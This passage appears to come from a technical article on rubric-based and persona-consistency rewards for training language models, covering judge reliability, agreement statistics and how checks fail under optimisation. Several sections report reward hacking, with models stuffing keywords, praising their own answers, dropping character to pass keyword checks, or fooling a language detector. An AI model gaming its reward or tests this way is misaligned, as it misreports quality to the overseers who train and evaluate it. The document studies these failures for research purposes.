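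| **Reward with weights by label** | | | 2.7/3.3 = 0.82 | 2.3/3.3 = 0.70 |

Reply B wins with equal weights, and Reply A wins with the medical ones. Both replies meet the second and fourth criteria, so those don't affect which one wins. Reply B wins only if the criteria for curtness and reticence together weigh more than the one for the name of the city. If these were the only two replies in a GRPO group, training would reinforce the winner equally strongly under either set of weights. A designer who borrowed the medical weights would therefore train Ilse to talk like Reply A.

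An unreliable judge can have the same effect. Suppose the judge is right only 70% of the time about curtness and reticence, and always right about the other criteria. With equal weights, Reply A averages (1 + 1 + 0.3 + 1 + 0.3)/5 = 0.72, and Reply B averages (0 + 1 + 0.7 + 1 + 0.7)/5 = 0.68. Reply A scores higher because the judge grades the one criterion that only Reply A meets more accurately than it grades curtness and reticence.

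A weighted sum also lets a reply make up for a serious failure with several minor successes. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prevents this by setting the reward to zero if a reply fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two of them. If naming Graz is essential, Reply B gets zero reward, which seems harsh when Ilse only ignored half the question. The rule suits the second criterion much better. If Ilse said "God rest him", she would show knowledge she can't have, and curtness shouldn't make up for that.

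### What is still verifiable

Anyone with the five verdicts and the weights can recompute Ilse's scores. A developer who is surprised that Reply A won can see that the name of the city decided it, change the weights and rescore every stored reply without running the judge again. A developer can't do this with a single overall rating, such as 7 out of 10. In the psychology-grounded method, a developer can read the judge's written analysis but has no calculation to check.

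The verdicts can't be verified the way a sum can. "He can come and ask" could mean that Ilse hasn't forgiven Anton, or that she is ready to. Two judges could reasonably disagree, and a judge that always gives the same verdict could still be wrong. Chen and colleagues include verifiability among the properties of a rubric, but they mean that its criteria are designed for independent and reproducible evaluation. Whether a judge achieves that depends partly on how the criteria are worded. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that criteria are ordinary text, so their ambiguity affects the training.

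More precise wording makes a verdict easier to reproduce, but it can change what the criterion measures. "Is curt" could become "uses no sentence longer than eight words", which a program could check. Reply B would then fail because its last sentence has nine.

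## How well persona scores agree with human judgement

If a score measures persona consistency, people who read the same conversation should mostly agree with it. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, compared three such scores with human ratings and then trained a model on one of them. Their characters are simulated users: a therapy patient, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a partner for small talk. Developers use simulated users to train and test other systems, such as tutors, but the simulations tend to drift from their personas. A depressed patient may become cheerful after a few turns, and a student may switch to whatever learning style is easiest to teach.

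### Three scores for one conversation

All three scores use the same judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. P is the profile, r₁ to r_T are the character's lines, and J(x, y) is 1 if the judge labels y consistent with x and 0 otherwise.

The prompt-to-line score is the share of lines that fit the profile:

prompt-to-line = (1/T) × Σₜ J(P, rₜ)

The line-to-line score compares each line, from the second onwards, with everything the character said earlier:

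line-to-line = (1/(T − 1)) × Σₜ minᵢ J(rᵢ, rₜ), for i < t

Because of the minimum, a line scores 0 if it conflicts with even one earlier line.

For the question-and-answer score, the judge writes K = 5 multiple-choice questions about the profile, with correct answers aₖ. The model playing the character answers them at each point in the conversation, and âₜₖ is its answer to question k at turn t:

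question-and-answer = (1/(T × K)) × Σₜ Σₖ J(aₖ, âₜₖ)

A sample conversation shows how the first two scores can fail. In his profile, Ethan is a brewery's sustainability coordinator who grew up in Wisconsin. In the conversation, Ethan, played by a model, says he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works for a search-and-rescue non-profit. The judge marks that line and the next one, about a cliff rescue, as inconsistent, but passes three more about his work at the same non-profit, so his prompt-to-line score is 0.6. It passes those three because it sees each line without the rest of the conversation, and on their own they suit an environmentalist.

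The line-to-line score can miss the problem entirely, because the invented details of Ethan's life may be consistent with each other. In small talk, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.992 on this score and 0.619 on the profile score. For two of the three models tested, the line-to-line score rose in longer conversations while the profile score fell.

The question-and-answer score has a different weakness. The model can read the profile while it answers, so it could correctly choose "Wisconsin" just after telling someone that Ethan comes from somewhere else.

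### Agreement beyond chance

In a study with 75 rating questions, thirty annotators saw the profile and the conversation so far and rated lines from 1 (completely inconsistent) to 6 (completely consistent). Abdulhai and colleagues counted ratings of 4 or more as "consistent" and compared them with the judge's verdicts.

| Agreement | Small talk | Education | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and people, prompt-to-line | 74.55% | 90.00% | 88.18% |
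| Judge and people, line-to-line | 94.32% | 89.77% | 89.77% |
| Judge and people, question-and-answer | 49.60% | 71.86% | 78.18% |
| People with one another | 71.34% | 70.82% | 74.93% |

With two possible verdicts, 49.6% is about what a coin toss would achieve. The judge found about 96% of small-talk lines consistent with earlier ones, so if the lines in the study were typical, a judge that approved every line would have scored nearly as high as 94.3%.

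Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement between pairs of raters, P, with the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose three people each judge ten lines spoken by the ship's cook. If all three give a line the same verdict, all three pairs of raters agree, but if they split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees. The table shows two invented sets of verdicts.

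| | Mostly consistent lines | Evenly mixed lines |
|---|---|---|
| All three say "consistent" | 7 lines | 4 lines |
| All three say "inconsistent" | 0 lines | 3 lines |
| Two to one | 3 lines, majority "consistent" | 3 lines, majority "inconsistent" |
| Observed agreement, P | (7 + 3 × ⅓)/10 = 0.80 | (7 + 3 × ⅓)/10 = 0.80 |
| Share of "consistent" verdicts | 27/30 = 0.90 | 15/30 = 0.50 |
| Chance agreement, Pₑ | 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 |
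| Kappa | −0.11 | 0.60 |

Both groups of raters agree 80% of the time. In the first group, raters who answered at random, saying "consistent" nine times in ten, would have agreed slightly more often, so this agreement is no evidence that the raters can identify the same inconsistent lines.

The annotators agreed with one another only weakly, with an average kappa of 0.303. Kappa was 0.213 for small talk, 0.242 for education, 0.259 for mental health and 0.497 for the question-and-answer items. In the paper's table, agreement between the judge and people averages 0.552.

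The paper's text gives different average kappas, 0.400 between the judge and people and 0.063 among people. The raw agreement rates also differ, at 76.73% and 69.16% in the text against 80.03% and 72.91% in the tables. The tables are probably more reliable, because the text's separate kappas for education (0.62) and mental health (0.52) match them and are too high to fit an overall average of 0.400. Abdulhai and colleagues repeat the text's averages on their project page, and the preprint's record lists only the original version, from 31 October 2025.

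The tables list a kappa of 0.504 beside the 49.6% agreement for small-talk questions. With two possible verdicts, Fleiss' chance agreement is at least 50%, so 49.6% agreement can't produce a positive kappa. The two columns must measure different things, or one of them contains an error.

### What agreement means when people disagree

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the judge is more reliable than human raters because it agrees with people more often than they agree with one another. But a judge can do that just by matching the majority. Suppose people split 84 to 16 on every line. Two randomly chosen people then agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time, which is about the average in the paper's table. A judge that always gives the majority verdict agrees with a randomly chosen person 84% of the time. The actual judge agreed with people 80% of the time, which is therefore good evidence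 that its ratings reflect common opinion, but not that it judges the characters better than people do.

The majority's opinion may also be the wrong standard. The annotators needed at least a high school education and good English, which is reasonable for judging small talk. But if the persona is a patient with depression, a clinician who disagrees with the majority might be right. Reporting the judge's agreement separately for lines on which nearly all annotators agreed and lines that divided them would help, because a mismatch is probably an error in the first group but may be another defensible reading in the second.

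Some of the judge's mistakes are clear-cut, because its answers contradict its own explanations. For the student conversations, the judge had to answer "yes" if a line contradicted the profile. One college student likes to connect ideas from different subjects. According to the judge's explanations, all five of the student's lines fit this profile, but three of the explanations end in "yes", so the student scores 0.4 instead of 1.0. Another student prefers to learn through practical scenarios. By the explanations, three of this student's five lines contradict the profile, yet the student scores 1.0 instead of 0.4.

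People agree much more when the question is narrower. For *TRACE BENCH*, seven annotators judged whether characters had met individual requirements from their profiles, with a kappa of 0.7255. The majority verdict matched the automated one on 558 of 600 items, or 93%. Models met about 85% of the requirements on average, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with the annotators roughly 85% of the time. The automated verdicts are clearly better than that, but only by about eight percentage points.

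This supports dividing a persona into small criteria, as a rubric does, but agreement on the criteria doesn't prove that the criteria together capture the character. *TRACE BENCH* acknowledges that a model can meet many requirements and still give a flat or unconvincing performance.

### Training on the score

Abdulhai and colleagues chose the prompt-to-line score as the reward because it agreed fairly well with human judgement and took little compute. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate conversations collected from three models. They then trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group average, and gave a separate reward to each line the character spoke.

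| Task | Original model | After imitation | After PPO | Relative gain from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.981 | 58.5% |
| Education | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.994 | 20.6% |
| Mental health | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.904 | 37.6% |

The percentages are relative increases in the score, and the absolute gains are 36, 17 and 25 points. The abstract reports that the method reduced inconsistency by more than 55%, but the table implies that the share of failed lines fell by 95%, 97% and 72%.

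Reinforcement learning added almost nothing in small talk, where imitation had already raised the score to 0.980. Some of the imitated conversations came from Mistral-7B, which scored 0.955 on that task, so copying may have been enough. The evidence for reinforcement learning comes from the other two tasks, especially mental health, where imitation made the model worse.

The gains also lasted in long conversations. The trained patient model's score fell from 0.953 in ten-line conversations to 0.877 in sixty-line ones, while the original model's fell from 0.738 to 0.571.

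These results show that the policy learned to score higher with the judge, but they are weaker evidence that it became better at playing a patient or student, because the trained score was also the main test score. The paper reports no line-to-line or question-and-answer scores after training. The test used new conversations but existing profiles. The human study included ten items per task from the trained models. The paper reports that people's ratings confirmed the improvement, but it doesn't give those ratings separately.

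The judge's reversed verdicts make the education result harder to interpret. If these errors were common and random, even a perfect student would score well below 1. The trained student scored 0.994, so either the errors are rare or the student learned to write lines that don't trigger them.

A different judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated ten conversations per task on more general qualities. It gave the trained models 92% for persona quality in small talk, 80% in education and 65% in mental health, where it gave only 40% for adaptivity. The paper doesn't report these ratings for the original model, so they can't show whether training helped or hurt. They suggest that the simulated patient still has considerable room for improvement despite its prompt-to-line score of 0.904.

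### Parts of the profile that never come up

A score can also be accurate about every line and still reveal little about the character, because most of the profile goes untested in the conversation. One sample character, Anaís, is a student from a Puerto Rican family in Chicago. According to her profile, she often switches between Spanish and English, loves Pablo Neruda and practices yoga. She scores 1.0, although in the five lines shown she speaks only English, talks mostly about how food connects people, and twice thanks her partner for his interest in her story.

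*TRACE BENCH* uses a simulated user who privately holds the checklist for the character and tries to steer the conversation naturally to each item. One character is Mateo, a senior accountant at the Port of Barcelona who insists on compliant paperwork. The user plays his cousin and asks him to release a shipment now and deal with the tax later. His profile says that he explains the legal obstacle, offers a compliant alternative and calmly ends the discussion if she persists. The model can be tested on this behaviour only if someone puts pressure on Mateo.

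The comparison with ordinary conversation uses a different, smaller set of characters than the benchmark's 200. The researchers took 95 public conversations, each 102 messages long, in which MiniMax's M2 model had played a character. They turned the characters' profiles into 1,112 items and had the same model play the characters again with the steering user.

| | Ordinary conversation | Steered conversation |
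|---|---|---|
| Items tested | 820 (73.74%) | 1,111 (99.91%) |
| Items failed | 24 | 185 |
| Failures as a share of items tested | 2.9% | 16.7% |

The steered conversations needed at most 65 messages. Their near-perfect coverage is partly built in, because the user can't end a conversation until every item is resolved or set aside as untestable. The failure rates are more informative, since M2 appeared to break about one requirement in 35 in the ordinary conversations but broke one in six under steering.

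The steering user deliberately tests boundaries, and a single slip counts as a failure even if the character recovers, so the second figure isn't simply the true one. Real users may be gentler with Mateo than his cousin is, or much rougher. But the missing coverage is a serious problem for scores based on ordinary conversation. In one of the public conversations, a character had an average judge score of 99.5 although the conversation tested only five of the character's nine requirements.

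The questions also affect how models compare. The researchers kept the requirements the same but rewrote the user's tactics to target weaknesses found in the first round, and the average share of requirements met across 26 models fell from 84.98% to 76.50%. GLM-5 rose from joint eighth to first on this measure, although the leading models were only a few points apart.

A reward for each line therefore can't train behavior that the conversations never call for. A policy could even raise its prompt-to-line score by staying on safe topics, as Anaís does.

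### When the character should change

Henry is a construction manager who hides frustration behind humor and thinks talking about feelings is a waste of time. The model playing the therapist has instructions to push gently past surface-level answers. Henry resists for four turns, then admits, "I'm afraid of getting exposed, I guess." The judge marks this line inconsistent because its vulnerability doesn't fit his reluctance to express emotion.

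A therapist would probably call this line progress. It also keeps some of Henry's reluctance, since he fears people will find out he isn't as put together as he pretends. The judge didn't have the therapist's question or the four turns of resistance, so it couldn't distinguish a gradual opening from a sudden change of character. A model trained on these verdicts would learn to keep Henry guarded however good the therapist was, so he would be a poor patient for testing therapists.

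Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats identity as static and may penalize justified changes. This makes low scores in the mental health task hard to interpret. Two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, scored 0.974 and 0.989 in small talk but only 0.639 and 0.459 as patients. They may have recovered implausibly fast or responded to therapy as a person would.

Accepting every change would be no better, because the judge would also accept a depressed patient who is cheerful after three turns. The judge needs a standard for when a change is justified. For novels, the stage-by-stage reference answers from Song and colleagues provide one.

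The experiments suggest that a model also needs to be given the character's current stage of development. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 62.4 out of 100 when it received an account of the character's development up to the current chapter, and 57.7 with the best alternative context. A much shorter hint, naming only the kind of change and the current stage, worked almost as well for two of the three models tested with it. An account of a different character's development didn't help Qwen3-32B at all, so the benefit came from the content rather than the format. A designer could try a similar hint with Henry's judge, such as adding that Henry has begun to trust the therapist.

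Song and colleagues also tested whether their score for development across the whole story depends on the order of the replies. When they shuffled or reversed the replies of the 32-billion-parameter model they had trained across the stages, its score fell by 8.8 to 23.0 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell by only 1.3 to 6.3 points, probably because its replies differed less from stage to stage. This test is useful for any persona score meant to allow for growth, because shuffling the replies of a character who never changes would not lower the score.

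The human evidence for these scores is encouraging but limited. Three annotators reviewed the judge's verdicts on 70 test questions, and a majority found 87.1% of the verdicts plausible. In 50 cases the annotators gave scores, which had a correlation of 0.96 with the judge's. But they arrived at their scores by adjusting the judge's verdict, which tends to pull people's scores towards the original, so independent scores would have been a stronger test.

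The way a novel's characters develop is also fixed in advance, but Henry doesn't come from a novel, and whether he should open up depends on what the therapist says. Song and colleagues leave for later work the problem of how an evaluator should decide whether a character in a live conversation should hold firm or shift when a user challenges it. One criterion for Henry could be whether something in the conversation gave him a reason to open up. The judge would have to read the whole conversation to apply it, and people might well disagree about what counts as a reason.

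### Training that ignores the persona

Persona scores can also change when the training reward has nothing to do with character. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on school mathematics problems, rewarding only the final answer. It also trained a version with the same reward but a randomly chosen persona added to each problem. Two language models then rated how well each version played 16 other personas on PersonaGym, a role-play benchmark.

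| PersonaGym measure | Original model | Mathematics only | Mathematics with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona consistency | 3.19 | 3.06 | 3.41 |
| Linguistic habits | 2.44 | 2.13 | 2.44 |
| Expected action | 2.69 | 2.84 | 2.97 |
| Action justification | 2.59 | 2.66 | 2.53 |
| Toxicity control | 2.91 | 3.25 | 3.03 |
| Average | 2.76 | 2.79 | 2.87 |

Ordinary mathematics training lowered the scores for consistency and for the character's manner of speaking. These declines did not show in the average score, which rose slightly because the model chose more suitable actions and avoided toxic replies more often.

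The evidence for a loss of consistency is weak. Every score on the five measures could be an average of 32 whole-number ratings, one from each of two judges for each of 16 personas. If so, the fall from 3.19 to 3.06 is a total of four points across the 32 ratings, which could easily be chance. The fall in linguistic habits is ten points, which is more convincing.

Oh and colleagues explain how a reward that ignores style can still change it. Suppose the model has several styles in which it could answer, and solves a problem in style s with probability μ(s). In their simplified model, training multiplies the probability of each style by

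1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) × μ(s)

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Styles in which the model solves more problems become more common. Say the model starts out equally likely to answer as a plain tutor, who is right 80% of the time, or as a rambling sailor, who is right 40% of the time. If e^(1/β) is 10, the multipliers are 8.2 and 4.6, and the sailor's share falls from 50% to 36%. The checker never penalized the sailor's voice, but the sailor made more mistakes. Adding personas during training gives the model practice at solving problems in those voices, which may be why the second version kept its linguistic habits.

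The paper's other main measure, persona stability, can reward a model for breaking character. It divides the model's accuracy with its worst persona by its accuracy with its best. Qwen3-32B scored 0.97 on a set of competition mathematics problems, although its personas included a kindergartener and someone described as dumb. That stability is useful to someone who wants correct answers, but a kindergartener who solves competition problems almost as well as a mathematician is badly out of character. A model that played the child faithfully would have a stability score close to zero.

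## What training does to a programmatic check

Suppose a designer tests the search for "Fuzhou" on a few hundred ordinary replies and finds few mistakes. Training then makes passing replies more common, including any bad ones the search lets through, so the search's error rate can change even though the search itself stays the same.

### If the error rates stay constant

Let g be the share of replies that are good. As before, a bad reply passes with probability p and a good one fails with probability q, so the average reward is

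R = (1 − q)g + p(1 − g) = p + (1 − p − q)g

Suppose a check passes a fraction p of bad replies and fails a fraction q of good ones. If p and q stay constant and add up to less than 1, the policy can raise the average reward R only by raising g, the share of its replies that are good. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, for example, going from 50% good replies to 90% raises R from 0.45 to 0.73. Under these conditions, training on even a poor check favors good replies.

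In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive the same condition for GRPO. In their model, a good reply's average advantage exceeds a bad one's by (1 − p − q)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If this difference is positive, good replies eventually dominate, and the errors affect only how long that takes. If it is negative, bad replies dominate. They trained a small Qwen model on Python problems with artificial errors in the reward, and training switched from improving the model to making it worse at about p + q = 1, as predicted.

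The model also implies that training can't reinforce a kind of reply the policy never writes, whether that's a good reply or a shortcut.

### If the policy can choose its mistakes

The argument breaks down when the policy can change which bad replies it writes. Suppose the model has three ways of answering the question about the opera singer's home town:

- It names the city in her voice. One time in ten it uses a nickname that the keyword list lacks, so 90% of these replies pass.
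- It drops the character and recites the city's name, which always passes.
- It stays in character and doesn't name the city, which never passes.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from a known result about training with a KL penalty of strength β. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty gives each option a probability proportional to

starting share × e^(reward/β)

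The table applies this to the three ways of answering, with invented starting shares and β = 0.05.

| Way of answering | Starting share | Pass rate | Starting share × e^(pass rate/β) | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In character, names the city | 50% | 0.9 | 0.50 × e¹⁸ ≈ 32.8 million | 57.5% |
| Out of character, recites the city | 5% | 1.0 | 0.05 × e²⁰ ≈ 24.3 million | 42.5% |
| In character, doesn't name the city | 45% | 0 | 0.45 × e⁰ = 0.45 | Almost 0% |

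The pass rate rises from 50% to about 94%, while the share of replies in character falls from 95% to about 58%. Replies that recite the name pass only slightly more often, but the exponential turns that small advantage into a factor of e², or about 7.4.

A careful designer would have caught this case before training, because every out-of-character reply passes and 53% of the in-character ones fail, which puts p + q well above 1. A small change makes the problem much harder to see. Suppose most of the replies without the city's name are out of character too, so that these make up 35% of all replies and in-character replies without the name make up only 10%. Now p is 12.5% and q is 25%, which looks acceptable. The next table shows what happens as the KL penalty gets weaker.

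| KL penalty, β | Pass rate | Replies in character |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 81% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 85% |
| 0.05 | 94% | 58% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 6% |

The keyword score and persona consistency rise together at first, then diverge. A designer who stopped checking at β = 0.2 would conclude that the keyword reward works well.

Both tables assume that the model learns ways of answering and can't pick out individual replies. If it could, every passing reply would become more likely by the same factor. There would still be 45 replies in character for every 5 recited, so the share in character would end at 90% in both examples. Oh and colleagues' formula for the plain tutor and the rambling sailor works this way, and Li and colleagues describe such training as a filter. Real models fall between these two cases because all their replies depend on the same weights. Only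 experiments can show how much damage a given check does.

Goodhart's law, which long predates language models, holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises for it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalises this idea. A proxy is hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. The untrained and trained singers in the first table are such a pair.

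Skalse and colleagues prove that, if a policy can mix its behaviours at random in any proportions, a proxy reward is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. A keyword reward for persona consistency is therefore hackable in principle, but the theorem doesn't establish whether training will find a policy that scores higher on the keyword check while being less consistent.

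### Errors that average out

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, give some reason for optimism that training can tolerate errors in a check. They trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems using deliberately corrupted test results. In the main experiment, each group of replies had a set probability of having all its results reversed. At error rates up to 20%, the trained models scored within one point of a model trained on correct results when both were graded on the real tests. They lost about two points at 30% and substantially more at 40%. The 95% interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse than clean training to 1.8 points better, so the uncertainty is larger than the measured loss at that rate.

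Reversing every result in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens 20% of the time, the average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times what it would be without reversals, so training pushes in the same direction but less strongly.

But Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time a problem came up, so a wrong program that passed once would usually fail the next time, and the policy couldn't learn to rely on it. A keyword search for "Fuzhou", by contrast, wrongly accepts "Not Fuzhou, whatever the programme notes claim" every time. The researchers acknowledge that their artificial noise doesn't represent such blind spots.

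In two further runs, a language model predicted the test results instead of running the tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, and the two judges differ in more than accuracy.

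### Errors that repeat

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most like a keyword reward. The models added and subtracted decimal numbers, and the checker rewarded correct answers plus any reply that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and still did most of the arithmetic. Accuracy improved but levelled off below that of clean training. Once nearly every reply contained the word, nearly every reply was rewarded, which left GRPO little signal to learn from.

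When the word was "python", accuracy fell to almost zero. Besides inserting the word, the models wrote Python-like code and made up the number it was supposed to print.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by the quality of the replies in which a phrase appeared before training. For each phrase, they averaged the advantages that a perfect checker would have given those replies. Common phrases found in better-than-average replies tended to produce a plateau, and common phrases found in worse replies produced a collapse. Rare phrases found in worse replies faded away. For the singer, this suggests checking how the model sounds when it says "Fuzhou". If it usually says the name in the voice of a travel guide, rewarding the name will probably make her sound more like a travel guide.

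The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well the trained models did. In another version of the experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers within a set distance of the right one, whether too high or too low. When it accepted only those that were too high, or only those that were too low, it made fewer errors at the start, but the trained models did worse, apparently because the one-sided errors pushed them towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

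Systematic false negatives did less harm. When one checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The other model, OLMo3-7B, fooled the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Changing language doesn't make an arithmetic answer worse, but a similar workaround in role-play could damage the persona. The keyword search wrongly rejects "On the Min, under the banyans", and a policy that learns to avoid such replies loses part of the singer's voice.

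Using a perfect checker on one training step in ten was enough to mostly repair the plateau, but preventing the collapse required using it on one step in two. There is no perfect checker for a persona, but a designer might get some of the benefit by having a slower, more careful judge score a fraction of the training steps.

### Mistakes the model already makes

Egashira and colleagues planted the errors they studied, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in a widely used set of programming problems with about three tests each. One group of models trained on those tests and another on about 105 extra tests per problem, with everything else the same. The main model had 1.5 billion parameters, and each version trained for 400 steps in five separate runs.

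The weak tests produced 8.37 points more training reward but almost no difference in ability. On new problems, the models trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with an upper bound of 0.75 points. Zhang also classified all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests. About 48% were wrong, and most of the rest had failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs or similar problems.

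The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. This is close to the filter case, in which training preserves the model's existing mistakes without favouring them. If a right program and a wrong one both pass in the same group, they get the same advantage. In only about 12% of the groups with a passing program did the extra tests find no correct one, so those groups reinforced only wrong programs. Larger models or longer training could give different results.

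Before training, Zhang also sampled 16 programs for each problem and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This predicted fairly accurately which problems would later reward wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80). A designer could take the same precaution with keys by sampling 16 replies to each question, having someone read the ones that pass, and dropping the questions where many of them are out of character.

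Li and colleagues suggest that a shortcut is more likely to spread during training when the same one works on many problems. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted the right product and one wrong answer for each. Before training, 12.8% of the rewarded answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training cut this to 2.5%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, it averaged 16.0% after training, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. At a higher learning rate, the shared wrong answer rose by 60 percentage points.

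The problems affect one another because they share the model's weights. If an answer passes on one problem and fails on the other 63, those failures lower its probability on all 64. An answer that passes on every problem has no failures to lower its probability. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the number of problems that accepted the same mistake no longer mattered.

By this reasoning, "Three Mountains" is a fairly safe error because it passes by mistake only on questions about Fuzhou. Reciting the whole profile is more dangerous because it passes on nearly every question about profile facts. This inference goes well beyond the experiment, where a shared mistake was the same two-digit answer, whereas reciting the profile is a shared habit that produces different words for each character. Li and colleagues haven't tested the idea on a full-sized language model.

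### "No. 0 1 2 3 4"

Exact checks can have the same problem if they cover only part of what the user wants. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studies IFBench, a benchmark that adds requirements to ordinary requests and checks them with a program. In one case, three language-model judges gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to the original request an average of 9.33 out of 10. When the request also required exactly five numbers in the reply, the model's entire answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4". It earned full credit from the program and 2.00 from the judges.

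The researchers then trained five model set-ups, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, rewarding each reply for the share of such requirements it met. The average score for meeting requirements rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while the average quality of the replies, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

Training with the reward lowered the quality of the model's answers even on prompts where it had already met the requirements. Quality fell by 1.26 points on those prompts. It fell the most, by 2.05 points, on prompts where the model met the requirements only after training.

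Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to a missing term. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reply, given a request and some requirements, satisfies

P(reply | request, requirements) ∝ P(requirements | reply, request) × P(reply | request)

The program is a proxy for the first term on the right, but the reward includes no proxy for the second, the probability of the reply given only the request. The proposed repair, CALIF, estimates this second term with ℓ, the average log-probability that the frozen starting model assigns to each token of the reply, given the request alone.

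CALIF then compares ℓ with two reference values. Before training, the starting model writes one reply to the request with its requirements and another to the request alone. The values of ℓ for these replies are ℓ₀ and ℓ₁. If r is the program's score, the new reward is

- r, if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- r + 0.1, if ℓ lies between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and r is above 0
- 0, if ℓ is above ℓ₁ or the reply meets no requirements

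(If ℓ₀ happens to be higher than ℓ₁, there is no bonus, and r counts only up to ℓ₁.)

The upper limit looks strange, since it punishes replies for being too probable. The results for Qwen3-1.7B show why it is there.

| Reward | Requirements met (0–100) | Quality (1–10) | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Program's score only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
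| Program's score plus a bonus that rises with ℓ | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

Rewarding probability directly produced the worst replies, because repetitive text is very easy to predict. The first repair therefore only gave the policy something else to exploit.

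Averaged across all five set-ups, CALIF raised the score for requirements to 34.64 and raised quality slightly, to 4.59. It kept about 43% of the gain in requirements from ordinary training, without the loss of quality. A stronger KL penalty didn't match this, because when Yoon and colleagues made it strong enough to restore the small Qwen model's original quality, the model's score for requirements rose only from 22.22 to 23.00. CALIF also beat the original models on 40 of 45 comparisons from three rubric-based benchmarks, while ordinary training beat them on 14.

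A bonus of only 0.1 is probably enough because GRPO magnifies small differences when all the replies in a group meet the requirements. The bonus matters much less when only some do.

That also limits what CALIF can fix. "No. 0 1 2 3 4" could still get the full program score, while a thoughtful answer with six numbers would get nothing if the number requirement were the only one. CALIF also assumes that the starting model answers the plain request well, which is doubtful for role-play. If the starting model tends to sound like a helpful assistant, it will assign a higher probability to a helpful assistant's reply than to a line about the banyans, and CALIF could give no bonus to the reply with the most character.

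### Watching a model find a planted bonus

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when a policy starts to exploit a flaw in the reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting the flaw themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores each reply with a rubric, and a second checks for an irrelevant feature that earns the reply an extra 0.5. The researchers record the two scores separately, so they can see when the total keeps rising but the rubric score doesn't.

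They trained Qwen3-4B on general instructions and on medical questions. Each run used one of four features: specific words, blessing phrases, a particular format, or praise for its own answer. They counted hacking as starting once both the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring replies with the feature passed set thresholds. The last column of the table gives each trained model's score on IFBench for the instruction runs or HealthBench for the medical runs.

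| Prompts | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Step when hacking began | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Medicine | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Medicine | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Medicine | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
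| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

The team saw no hacking in the other two runs, which gave a bonus for blessing phrases on instructions and for format on medical questions. It suspects that the model produced these features too rarely for the bonus to reinforce them in the time available.

The instruction run gave a bonus for the word "empower", and several of the programs that later searched the training logs labeled the result keyword stuffing. The model scored 31.7 on IFBench before training, and the bonus for one harmless word turned a small gain over that score into a loss. Two of the three medical models still finished above their starting score of 42.8, though below the model trained without a bonus. Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage in both settings.

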